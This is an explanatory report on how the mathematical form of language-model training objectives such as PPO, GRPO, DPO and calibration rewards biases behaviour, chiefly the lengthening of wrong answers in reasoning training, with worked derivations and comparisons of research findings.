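# How the mathematical form of a training objective biases a language model's behavior

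## What a training objective is and how its form can bias a model

A training objective is the formula that training optimizes in a machine learning model. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the formula turns the model's responses into a single number. Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps that improve that result. The core of the formula is either a reward, which training increases, or a loss, which training decreases. Developers often add penalties for unwanted side effects.

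*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. The last stage optimizes for quality, using either human preferences between responses or an automatic check of whether an answer is right. Most of the formulas below belong to this last stage.

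Two teams can train the same model with the same examples and the same raters and get models that behave differently because they wrote the training objective differently. In this report, an objective bias is a systematic tendency in a model's behavior that comes from how its developers wrote the objective, with data and raters held fixed.

### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I just got a funky phone case!", which splits into nine tokens. Most of its words are single tokens, but "funky" becomes "fun" and "ky".

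Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Drawing a token, appending it and repeating the process yields a response $y$. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, a policy, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The probability of a whole response is a product:

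$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so training code uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token.

The product shrinks quickly with length, even when every token is highly probable. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a particular 100-token response has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a 200-token response about 7 in 10 billion. The natural logarithms are about −10.5 and −21.1, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the sum. Any formula that contains a response's log-probability therefore depends on its length, unless the developer corrects for it.

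### From a gradient step to the policy gradient

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters $\theta$ raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Adding a small multiple of it to $\theta$ makes $y$ more likely, and subtracting one makes $y$ less likely.

A toy model with only two tokens, A and B, illustrates this. It keeps one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Both scores start at 0, so each token has probability 0.5. The gradient of $\log\pi(A)$ is then +0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's. Adding a step of size 0.4 along this gradient moves the scores to 0.2 and −0.2, which raises A's probability to about 0.60. Subtracting the same step from the starting scores lowers it to about 0.40. B's probability moves the other way because the two must sum to 1. With a realistic vocabulary, many more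 tokens could gain the probability that A loses, and the formula may not determine which of them does.

Training methods differ largely in the number that multiplies this gradient. Wang and colleagues call this number the gradient coefficient and use it to compare many methods on one scale. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is the same for every token of every example. In a method that trains only on correct samples, it is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning also allows negative values, so training can make a response less likely as well as more likely.

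Reinforcement learning starts from a stated goal, which is to make the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$ as large as possible. $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses that the model itself samples. In mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifiable reward, which an automatic check sets to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the goal, known as the policy gradient, is

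$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum on the right is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely, and the bracket in front sets the size and sign of the step along it. The baseline $b(x)$ is typically an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. The difference $R-b$ estimates the advantage, or how much better this response scored than the baseline. If two of eight sampled responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

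Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the derivation in detail, but its two main steps are short. $J$ is a sum, over all possible responses, of probability times reward. Differentiating it produces $\nabla\pi$, and the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the result back into an average that a computer can estimate from samples. The baseline drops out of that average:

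$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting $b(x)$ therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, with a sensible baseline, makes individual estimates less noisy. The argument works only because $b$ does not depend on the sampled response.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method for this stage, estimates the advantage with a learned value model, a second network that predicts how much reward a half-finished response will earn. It also takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, during which the policy drifts away from the version that produced them. Its objective is

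$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$A_t$ is the estimated advantage at token $t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. The clip function keeps the ratio in a range around 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, its term in the gradient no longer raises its probability. While the two policies are still identical, every ratio is 1 and the gradient reduces to the policy gradient above.

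The value model is usually about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{|y_i|}\Big]$$

$$S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}$$

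$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The GRPO loss is the first expression with its sign reversed, so minimizing the loss maximizes the objective. $S_i$ is the sum of the terms for all tokens in response $i$, and dividing it by $|y_i|$ gives an average per token. $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and every token in that response gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The ratio and clipping are the same as in PPO, with an extra index for the response. $\text{KL}_{i,t}$ is a per-token estimate of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In *DeepSeekMath*, the group had 64 responses and $\beta$ was 0.04. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to the field, developers often sample far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because the advantage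 comes entirely from comparing a response with the rest of its group.

In the earlier group of eight, with two correct responses, the standard deviation is about 0.43. Dividing by it changes the advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to about 1.73 and −0.58. In a group of eight with four correct responses, the advantages are 1 and −1.

The divisions by $|y_i|$ and by the standard deviation in these formulas have no counterpart in the policy gradient. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the gradient from the expected reward and concluded that neither division belongs there. The published PPO objective also varies between papers. The version in *DeepSeekMath* includes a division by response length, which Liu and colleagues omit.

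### The KL penalty and DPO

Where no automatic check exists, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. The standard assumption behind it, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then maximizes

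$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as they diverge. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10. The KL term is then about 0.37, so with $\beta=0.1$ the shift improves the objective only if it raises expected reward by more than 0.037.

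*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it should preserve the variety of the model's output. The first reason is weaker when an automatic check replaces the reward model, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty in their reasoning experiments by setting $\beta$ to zero. When developers use PPO to train on human preferences, they usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss.

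Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips both the reward model and the sampling during training. The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which ties each reward function to a best policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned that link around, wrote the reward in terms of the policy and put it into the Bradley-Terry model. A normalizing term that would be very expensive to compute cancels, and what remains is a loss on preference pairs:

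$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. The fraction inside $h$ measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training. $h$ is the logarithm of this fraction, and $\beta h$ acts as an implicit reward, so the loss falls as the preferred response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. A gradient step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down with equal weight, and this weight is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Each log-probability is summed over tokens and not divided by length.

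### Calibration and scoring rules

Some objectives reward a model for the confidence it states as well as for its answer. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are yes.

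A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated confidence $c$ and an outcome. The Brier score is the squared distance between $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When used as a reward, it is negated, giving $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. The log score is $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99 percent confidence is about 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score.

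Both are proper, which means that a model gets the highest expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and the term before it is negative except at $c=p$, where it is zero. With $p=0.7$, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of −0.21, and stating 100 percent gives −0.30.

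The result changes if the reward is minus the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than minus its square. The expected reward for a model with $p=0.7$ is then −0.42 if it states 70 percent and −0.30 if it states 100 percent, so stating 100 percent maximizes its expected reward.

The calculation assumes $p$ is fixed. This is reasonable for a weather forecaster but less so for a model that writes both the answer and the confidence, because the chance of being right depends on which answer it writes.

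### What counts as objective bias

A model can pick up a tendency from its training data alone. Rafailov and colleagues mention a common misconception that half of all people believe. A model that matched human-written text perfectly might state the misconception as fact in half of its answers about it. A better formula for matching text would only bring a model closer to that behavior.

Raters can also bias a model toward long answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect mathematical answers as correct. A model trained with such a judge as its reward may well produce longer wrong answers, and the fix is a better judge. Human raters can pass on a preference for long answers in much the same way.

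Researchers can test whether an objective's form biases a model by changing only the formula and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In earlier work, Xiao and colleagues come closest to isolating the formula's effect in this way. They describe an "algorithmic bias" that persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In their simplest example, 51 percent of labelers prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the majority's favorite a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximizes expected reward without any penalty produces that response every time. This happens even though the labelers are sincere and their labels are correct.

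Whether that outcome counts as bias depends on what the developer wanted. A team that wants the single most popular answer would not call it bias. No model is trained without an objective, so there is no neutral standard, and an objective's bias can be identified only by comparing the objective with another one or with a stated aim.

The training data and the algorithm can also both contribute to a bias in the same model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when DPO made models wordier, many researchers blamed preference data in which the preferred responses were longer, while others began to question the algorithm.

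Form here includes the shape of the reward formula. A reader might object that a reward is the developer's statement of what the model should do, so if a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones leads to bad habits, the developer asked for the wrong thing. On this view, calling the result a bias of mathematical form stretches the term to cover every badly chosen goal.

This is partly right, but the distinction it relies on is hard to draw. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, split a reward into an evaluator, which decides whether an answer is correct, and two scoring functions, which set the reward for correct and incorrect answers at each level of stated confidence. Two developers can agree on all the evaluator's verdicts and still choose different scoring functions, as with the squared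 and plain distances above. The evaluator belongs in the same category as the raters, but the scoring functions are part of the formula, since changing them passes the same test as changing a divisor.

GRPO further blurs the line between the reward and the formula, since *DeepSeekMath* presents the division by the standard deviation as a way of normalizing rewards. A rule separating the two would have to split that fraction between them. Readers who still prefer to call the reward functions a goal can treat the cases that involve them as misspecified goals, and the mechanisms stay the same.

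### Three routes from form to behavior

The form of an objective can bias a model's behavior because the best possible solution is itself skewed. Under the plain-distance reward, for example, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right earns the most on average by claiming certainty, so better optimization brings it closer to that biased answer. This kind of bias is the easiest to predict, because people can often calculate the optimum by hand before any training.

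A mismatched update is a different fault, in which the stated goal may be sound but the training steps do not follow its gradient. Some mismatches are harmless. The group mean in GRPO includes the reward of the response being compared with it, and Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that without division by the standard deviation this shrinks the expected advantage by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. In a group of eight, every response's expected advantage is seven-eighths of its proper size, which amounts to a slightly smaller step size. A mismatch causes bias when the factor varies between responses or outcomes, because the update then favors some over others for reasons that are not part of the goal. To avoid this, *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents with GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

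A mismatch can overlap with a skewed optimum. An update that fails to follow the stated goal may closely follow an unstated objective whose own optimum is skewed. This still counts as a mismatch because analyzing the stated goal would never reveal the problem.

A loose loss leaves some of the model's behavior undetermined, and the dynamics of training settle the rest. In DPO, for example, the policy equals the reference model before training, so the fraction inside $h$ is 1 for both responses and the loss for a pair is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If the preferred response then becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ falls to about 0.626. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the same is true of a whole family of preference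 losses, because reducing them requires only that the gap between the two log-probabilities grow. The loss does not specify which responses should gain the lost probability. That depends on the network, its starting point and the particular pairs, so this kind of bias is the hardest to predict from the formula alone.

A mismatched update makes wrong answers grow longer in reasoning training and makes forecasts overconfident when training divides by the spread of rewards. The plainest case of a loose loss is refusals that disappear during refusal training. Verbosity after preference training also fits this category best, though less neatly, because DPO's steps do follow the gradient of its own loss and the open question is how the gap between two responses widens. In the remaining cases, the optimum itself is skewed. Right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, confidence rewards teach a model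 to stop answering even though each term in them can look sensible by itself, and a reward with a KL penalty reduces variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward this loss of variety to the expected reward itself.

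## Wrong answers that grow longer in reasoning training

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had taught to reason by applying GRPO with verifiable rewards to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first. During training, the model's responses grew steadily longer while its accuracy rose, a pattern that several other groups reproduced. Some responses went back over earlier steps and corrected them, which researchers came to call the "aha moment". Many people took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reflect, but Liu and colleagues suggested that a division in GRPO's formula caused part of the growth.

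Liu and colleagues also had reasons to doubt the link between length and reflection. On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but in nearly half of the cases its reflective responses were no more accurate than its other responses to the same question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may still have helped during training by leading the model to explore more approaches.

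### How dividing by length changes the penalty

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so at the start of an update, the gradient of each token's log-probability has a weight of $\hat A_i/|y_i|$, apart from a factor of $1/G$ that is the same for every response. The longer the response, the smaller the weight on each of its tokens.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The success rate is 25%, as in the earlier group of eight with two correct responses, so the correct response again has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of about −0.0058 in a wrong response of 100 tokens and about −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore penalizes each token of the shorter response ten times as heavily, even though both responses are equally wrong. Among correct responses, the division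 favors brevity, since each token of a short response gets a larger boost.

Long wrong answers can become more common even though they are penalized, because responses compete for probability and long ones receive a weaker penalty. Suppose the first token commits the model to either the 100-token wrong answer or the 1,000-token one, each with probability 0.5. As in the toy model with tokens A and B, making one option less likely makes the other more likely. Without the division by length, the penalties would cancel on average. With it, each sample of the short answer lowers the short option's score by about 0.0029 times the step size, while each sample of the long answer raises the short option's score by only about 0.00029 times the step size. The model therefore becomes more likely to choose the long answer, even though both answers earn a reward of 0. This is a mismatched update, because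 the expected reward doesn't depend on length.

Whether the average response gets longer or shorter should then depend on how often the model succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that low accuracy leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones, but that the effect is minor in GRPO because correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to each step. In the example above, one advantage of 1.73 balances three of −0.58. This balance might keep the average length steady, but correct answers would still get shorter and wrong ones longer. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.

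GRPO's length bias is also limited to groups that contain both right and wrong responses. When all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so dividing by response length has no effect. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in a popular set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Only 46.9 percent of the problems produced both right and wrong answers.

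### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues named their corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by response length and by the spread of rewards. The code divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of $|y_i|$. This keeps the updates to a manageable size and scales all responses alike.

The researchers compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba. They trained it on questions from the MATH dataset, with a reward based on checking the final answer. They tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench).

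Under both methods, responses lengthened as the reward rose, as they had in R1-Zero. After the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer with GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and reasoning performance did not decline. Results were similar on a Llama model from Meta. GRPO raised both accuracy and length, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO greatly reduced the growth in length.

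This is good evidence that GRPO's formula lengthens responses, since both runs used the same data and reward. It is weaker evidence about the length division, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the spread of rewards, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. Hard questions tend to get long responses, so changing their weight could affect length too. A run that removed only the length division would have separated the two effects.

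The early rise in length also needs another explanation, because it happened under Dr. GRPO too. A model that at first shows little working can raise its reward by writing out more steps, and an unbiased method would encourage that. Liu and colleagues therefore argue only that the formula contributes to the growth.

### The same division in PPO code

Some groups reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length using PPO instead of GRPO. PPO's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, sums over tokens without dividing by response length. But when they checked the code of five open-source projects that implement PPO for language models (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), they found that all five divided the loss by response length. The PPO replications therefore don't show that responses lengthen without this division, and they don't rule out GRPO's formula as a cause of the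 growth.

The mismatch between formula and code predates DeepSeek's publication of GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed size and average the loss over each block. Dividing by that fixed size is harmless and helps with numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by the length of each response, which varies.

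### Length and the value of the PPO loss

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different account of why PPO makes failed answers longer. It starts from the way PPO turns the value model's predictions into advantages. With tokens numbered from 0 to $T-1$, the calculation runs backward from the end of the response:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

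Here $V_t$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one. Nothing follows the last token, so $\hat A_T$ and $V_T$ are both zero. The surprise at token $t$, $\delta_t$, is how much better or worse things turned out than the value model had predicted. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, determines how far back a surprise counts. With $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise counts at 95 percent of its size one token earlier and about 36 percent twenty tokens earlier.

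Adding up the advantages of all the tokens counts each surprise many times. The surprise at token $k$ gets a total weight of $1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^k$, which soon approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 when $\lambda=0.95$. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the predictions change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ from token to token, so that the only large surprise comes at the end. They call this last surprise $R$. It equals the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. Averaged over the response, the loss then varies as

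$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

with an error of up to about $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$. For a wrong answer with $R=-0.5$ and $\lambda=0.95$, this works out to $10/T$. The loss is about 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. For a correct answer, $R$ is positive and the loss is negative, so a shorter response has the lower loss.

The $T$ in the denominator comes from averaging the loss over the response, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO codebases. If the code summed the loss instead, the result would be about 10 for every long wrong response. At 1,000 tokens, predictions that shift by only 0.0005 per token could produce an error of 0.01, as large as the main term.

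To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on four problems from OlympiadBench. They chose problems the model never solved, so the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. Responses grew longer, up to a limit of 20,000 tokens, and the loss fell as they grew. Fatemi and colleagues call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss was the main cause of the growth.

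Responses in the experiment grew without any reward for success, which is hard to explain as learned reasoning. The correlation between loss and length is less informative because, under the formula, the average loss of a wrong response falls when its length rises, whatever caused the rise. A better test would use a loss that doesn't depend on length. Setting $\lambda=1$ should achieve this, since the main term is then $-R$ at every length. But when Fatemi and colleagues tried it on four OlympiadBench problems, the targets for the value model grew uncontrollably, so the run is not a clean test.

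Even if longer responses have lower loss, training does not necessarily favor them. Training changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model sampled, rather than comparing the losses of different responses and moving toward the lowest, so loss values can be a poor guide to its effects. In GRPO, for example, every ratio $\rho$ is 1 at the start of an update, so a response's average is its advantage, whatever its length. Judged by loss values, GRPO would have no length bias. Dr. GRPO omits the division by length, so a wrong response of 1,000 tokens would have ten times the loss of one with 100 tokens, which would suggest a strong bias toward short wrong answers. The gradients instead show that GRPO favors long wrong answers and Dr. GRPO favors neither length.

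Their conclusion about PPO can still be right, and the advantages of individual tokens support it better. Suppose the value model predicts 0 at every token of a response that ends with a reward of −0.5. The final token, which ends the response, gets the full advantage of −0.5. A token 100 places earlier, where the model chose to continue, gets $-0.5\times0.95^{100}$, or about −0.003. Training therefore penalizes stopping much more than continuing, so failed responses should grow longer even if the code does not divide by their length. For correct answers the signs flip, and training encourages stopping.

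This mechanism depends on errors in the value model. If that model correctly predicted −0.5 throughout, training would not push answers to become longer or shorter. On four problems that always end in the same reward, a value model should learn this prediction fairly easily, and answers should then grow more slowly. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to the value model keeps its predictions too close to zero, which would leave some of the push toward longer answers.

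### The objection to Liu and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation for GRPO. They argue that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as tokens to divide by, so length affects the loss less simply than Liu and colleagues imply.

This is correct about the value of the loss and the total push on a response. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets ten times as many pushes as one of 100 tokens, each a tenth as strong. But the policy gradient applies a full-strength push to every token. By that standard, GRPO penalizes the longer response too little, and the extra terms in the sum don't restore the weight of any one token.

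The two groups also agree on the direction of the bias. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that GRPO encourages longer responses when the advantage is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Their proof for negative advantages shows that making the end-of-response token less likely lowers the loss, but it holds all the earlier tokens fixed. In a real update, training also makes those earlier tokens less likely. At each of them the model continued instead of stopping, so stopping becomes more likely at those points. Which effect is larger depends on the weights on the tokens, and therefore on the division by length. Fatemi and colleagues' result for correct answers compares the first tokens of a short and a long response and relies on the ratio of the two lengths, which is essentially Liu and colleagues' argument.

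Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, agree that dividing by length favors short responses through larger gradients per token. But they argue that leaving out the division favors long responses, because 500 tokens add up to a much larger gradient than 50, and that no compromise between the two is correct. They instead generate pairs of responses in parallel and train only on segments of equal length.

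But a larger gradient does not by itself create a preference for length. In the example with two wrong answers, the undivided penalties cancel on average even though one answer has ten times as many tokens. The undivided version is noisier, though, because a single very long response can dominate a step. Shen and colleagues describe Dr. GRPO as reducing bias in exchange for higher gradient variance. With small groups, that noise could disrupt training enough to make equal-length segments worth using.

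### A KL charge that grows with length

A KL penalty can work against the growth in length. The divergence between the policy and the reference model over a whole response is the expected sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. When developers use PPO and subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, a longer response therefore usually has a larger total penalty. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token and $\beta$ is 0.04. The total penalty is then 0.08 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.8 for one of 1,000 tokens, which is most of the reward for a correct answer.

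The penalty applies to both right and wrong answers, so it does not specifically correct the bias toward long wrong ones. If every response received the same reward, the best policy under the penalty would be the reference model itself, with its usual range of lengths. The penalty therefore mainly discourages growth beyond that range, and does not favor ever shorter answers.

GRPO as published weakens this brake. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) writes out the objective with the KL term inside the average over tokens, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens with the same average log-ratio then receive the same penalty, 0.0008. Many reasoning recipes, including the one that Liu and colleagues use, drop the KL penalty altogether.

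In one experiment, Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four problems that the model never solved, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term could affect training. The responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, although the plot tracks only the shortest responses. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter responses probably have a lower KL penalty.

That explanation is incomplete. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the KL term and its gradient are zero. Numerical noise or some other detail of the code would have to move the policy away from the reference model first, and the penalty should then pull it back toward that model's much longer responses. The run does show that identical failures can lead to very different lengths under PPO and GRPO, but it is weak evidence that KL penalties generally shorten responses.

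### How much of the growth the formula explains

The clearest way to find out how much the division matters is to change it and leave the rest of the training setup alone. One widely used alternative comes from DAPO, a 2025 training recipe from the Chinese company ByteDance. It adds up the terms for every token in the group and divides once by the total number of tokens:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}S_i\Big]$$

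$S_i$ is the same sum as in GRPO, without the KL term. Within a group, tokens in long and short wrong responses now have the same weight. The divisor still varies with the total length of the group's responses, whereas in Dr. GRPO it is constant.

The size of the length bias depends on the model as well as the formula. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared GRPO's division with DAPO's. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training with GRPO's version was unstable and left wrong answers much longer than correct ones, which they interpreted as a sign of too little pressure against long wrong answers. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training was stable. The likely reason is that response lengths for the same question varied more in the Qwen base model. If all the responses to a question were equally long, GRPO and DAPO would weight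 them in the same way. At the start of training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 110 percent of their mean in the Qwen base model, but only 45 percent in the distilled model, which had already learned to write long reasoning.

Nohara and colleagues failed to replicate a method meant to shorten responses, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. On both models they tried, responses grew longer than under DAPO, particularly late in training. They suspect that the filter also removed the long wrong responses, so training never penalized them. That would be an extreme case of the weak penalty in GRPO.

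Their other results show that responses can still grow without GRPO's division. With DAPO's formula and a single gradient step per batch, the responses of Qwen3-1.7B-Base lengthened throughout training. When the researchers took many steps per batch, responses began to shrink and accuracy fell. Both runs used the same normalization, so the number of steps per batch, a setting not meant to control length, can outweigh the divisor's effect.

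R1-Zero itself does not fit the simplest version of the formula's story. Liu and colleagues measured the average length of its responses to the 500 MATH questions, in characters, and compared them with those of the pretrained model:

| | Before training | After training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct answers both before and after training. If the division had been the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown much more than correct ones. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out responses that hit the length limit, and because R1-Zero solved harder questions than the pretrained model did, which raises the average length of its correct answers. But the pretrained model's wrong answers, which probably came more often from hard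 questions, were less than twice as long as its correct ones. A change in the mix of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the eightfold growth in R1-Zero's correct answers, most of which probably has some other cause.

Samineni and colleagues found a pattern closer to what the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few numbers to reach a target. Incorrect responses first became shorter and then much longer, while correct responses lengthened only slightly. When they trained only on correct responses, both kinds stayed at similar lengths. They concluded that the growth came mainly from training on incorrect responses, with the advantage spread evenly over the tokens and scaled by length.

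They did not run GRPO without the length division, though, and the mix of questions could also explain part of their result. As wrong answers became rarer during training, a growing share of them came from puzzles the model found hard, which tend to draw longer attempts. The comparison with training on correct answers shows that penalizing wrong answers affects length, but not how much of the effect comes from dividing the penalty by length.

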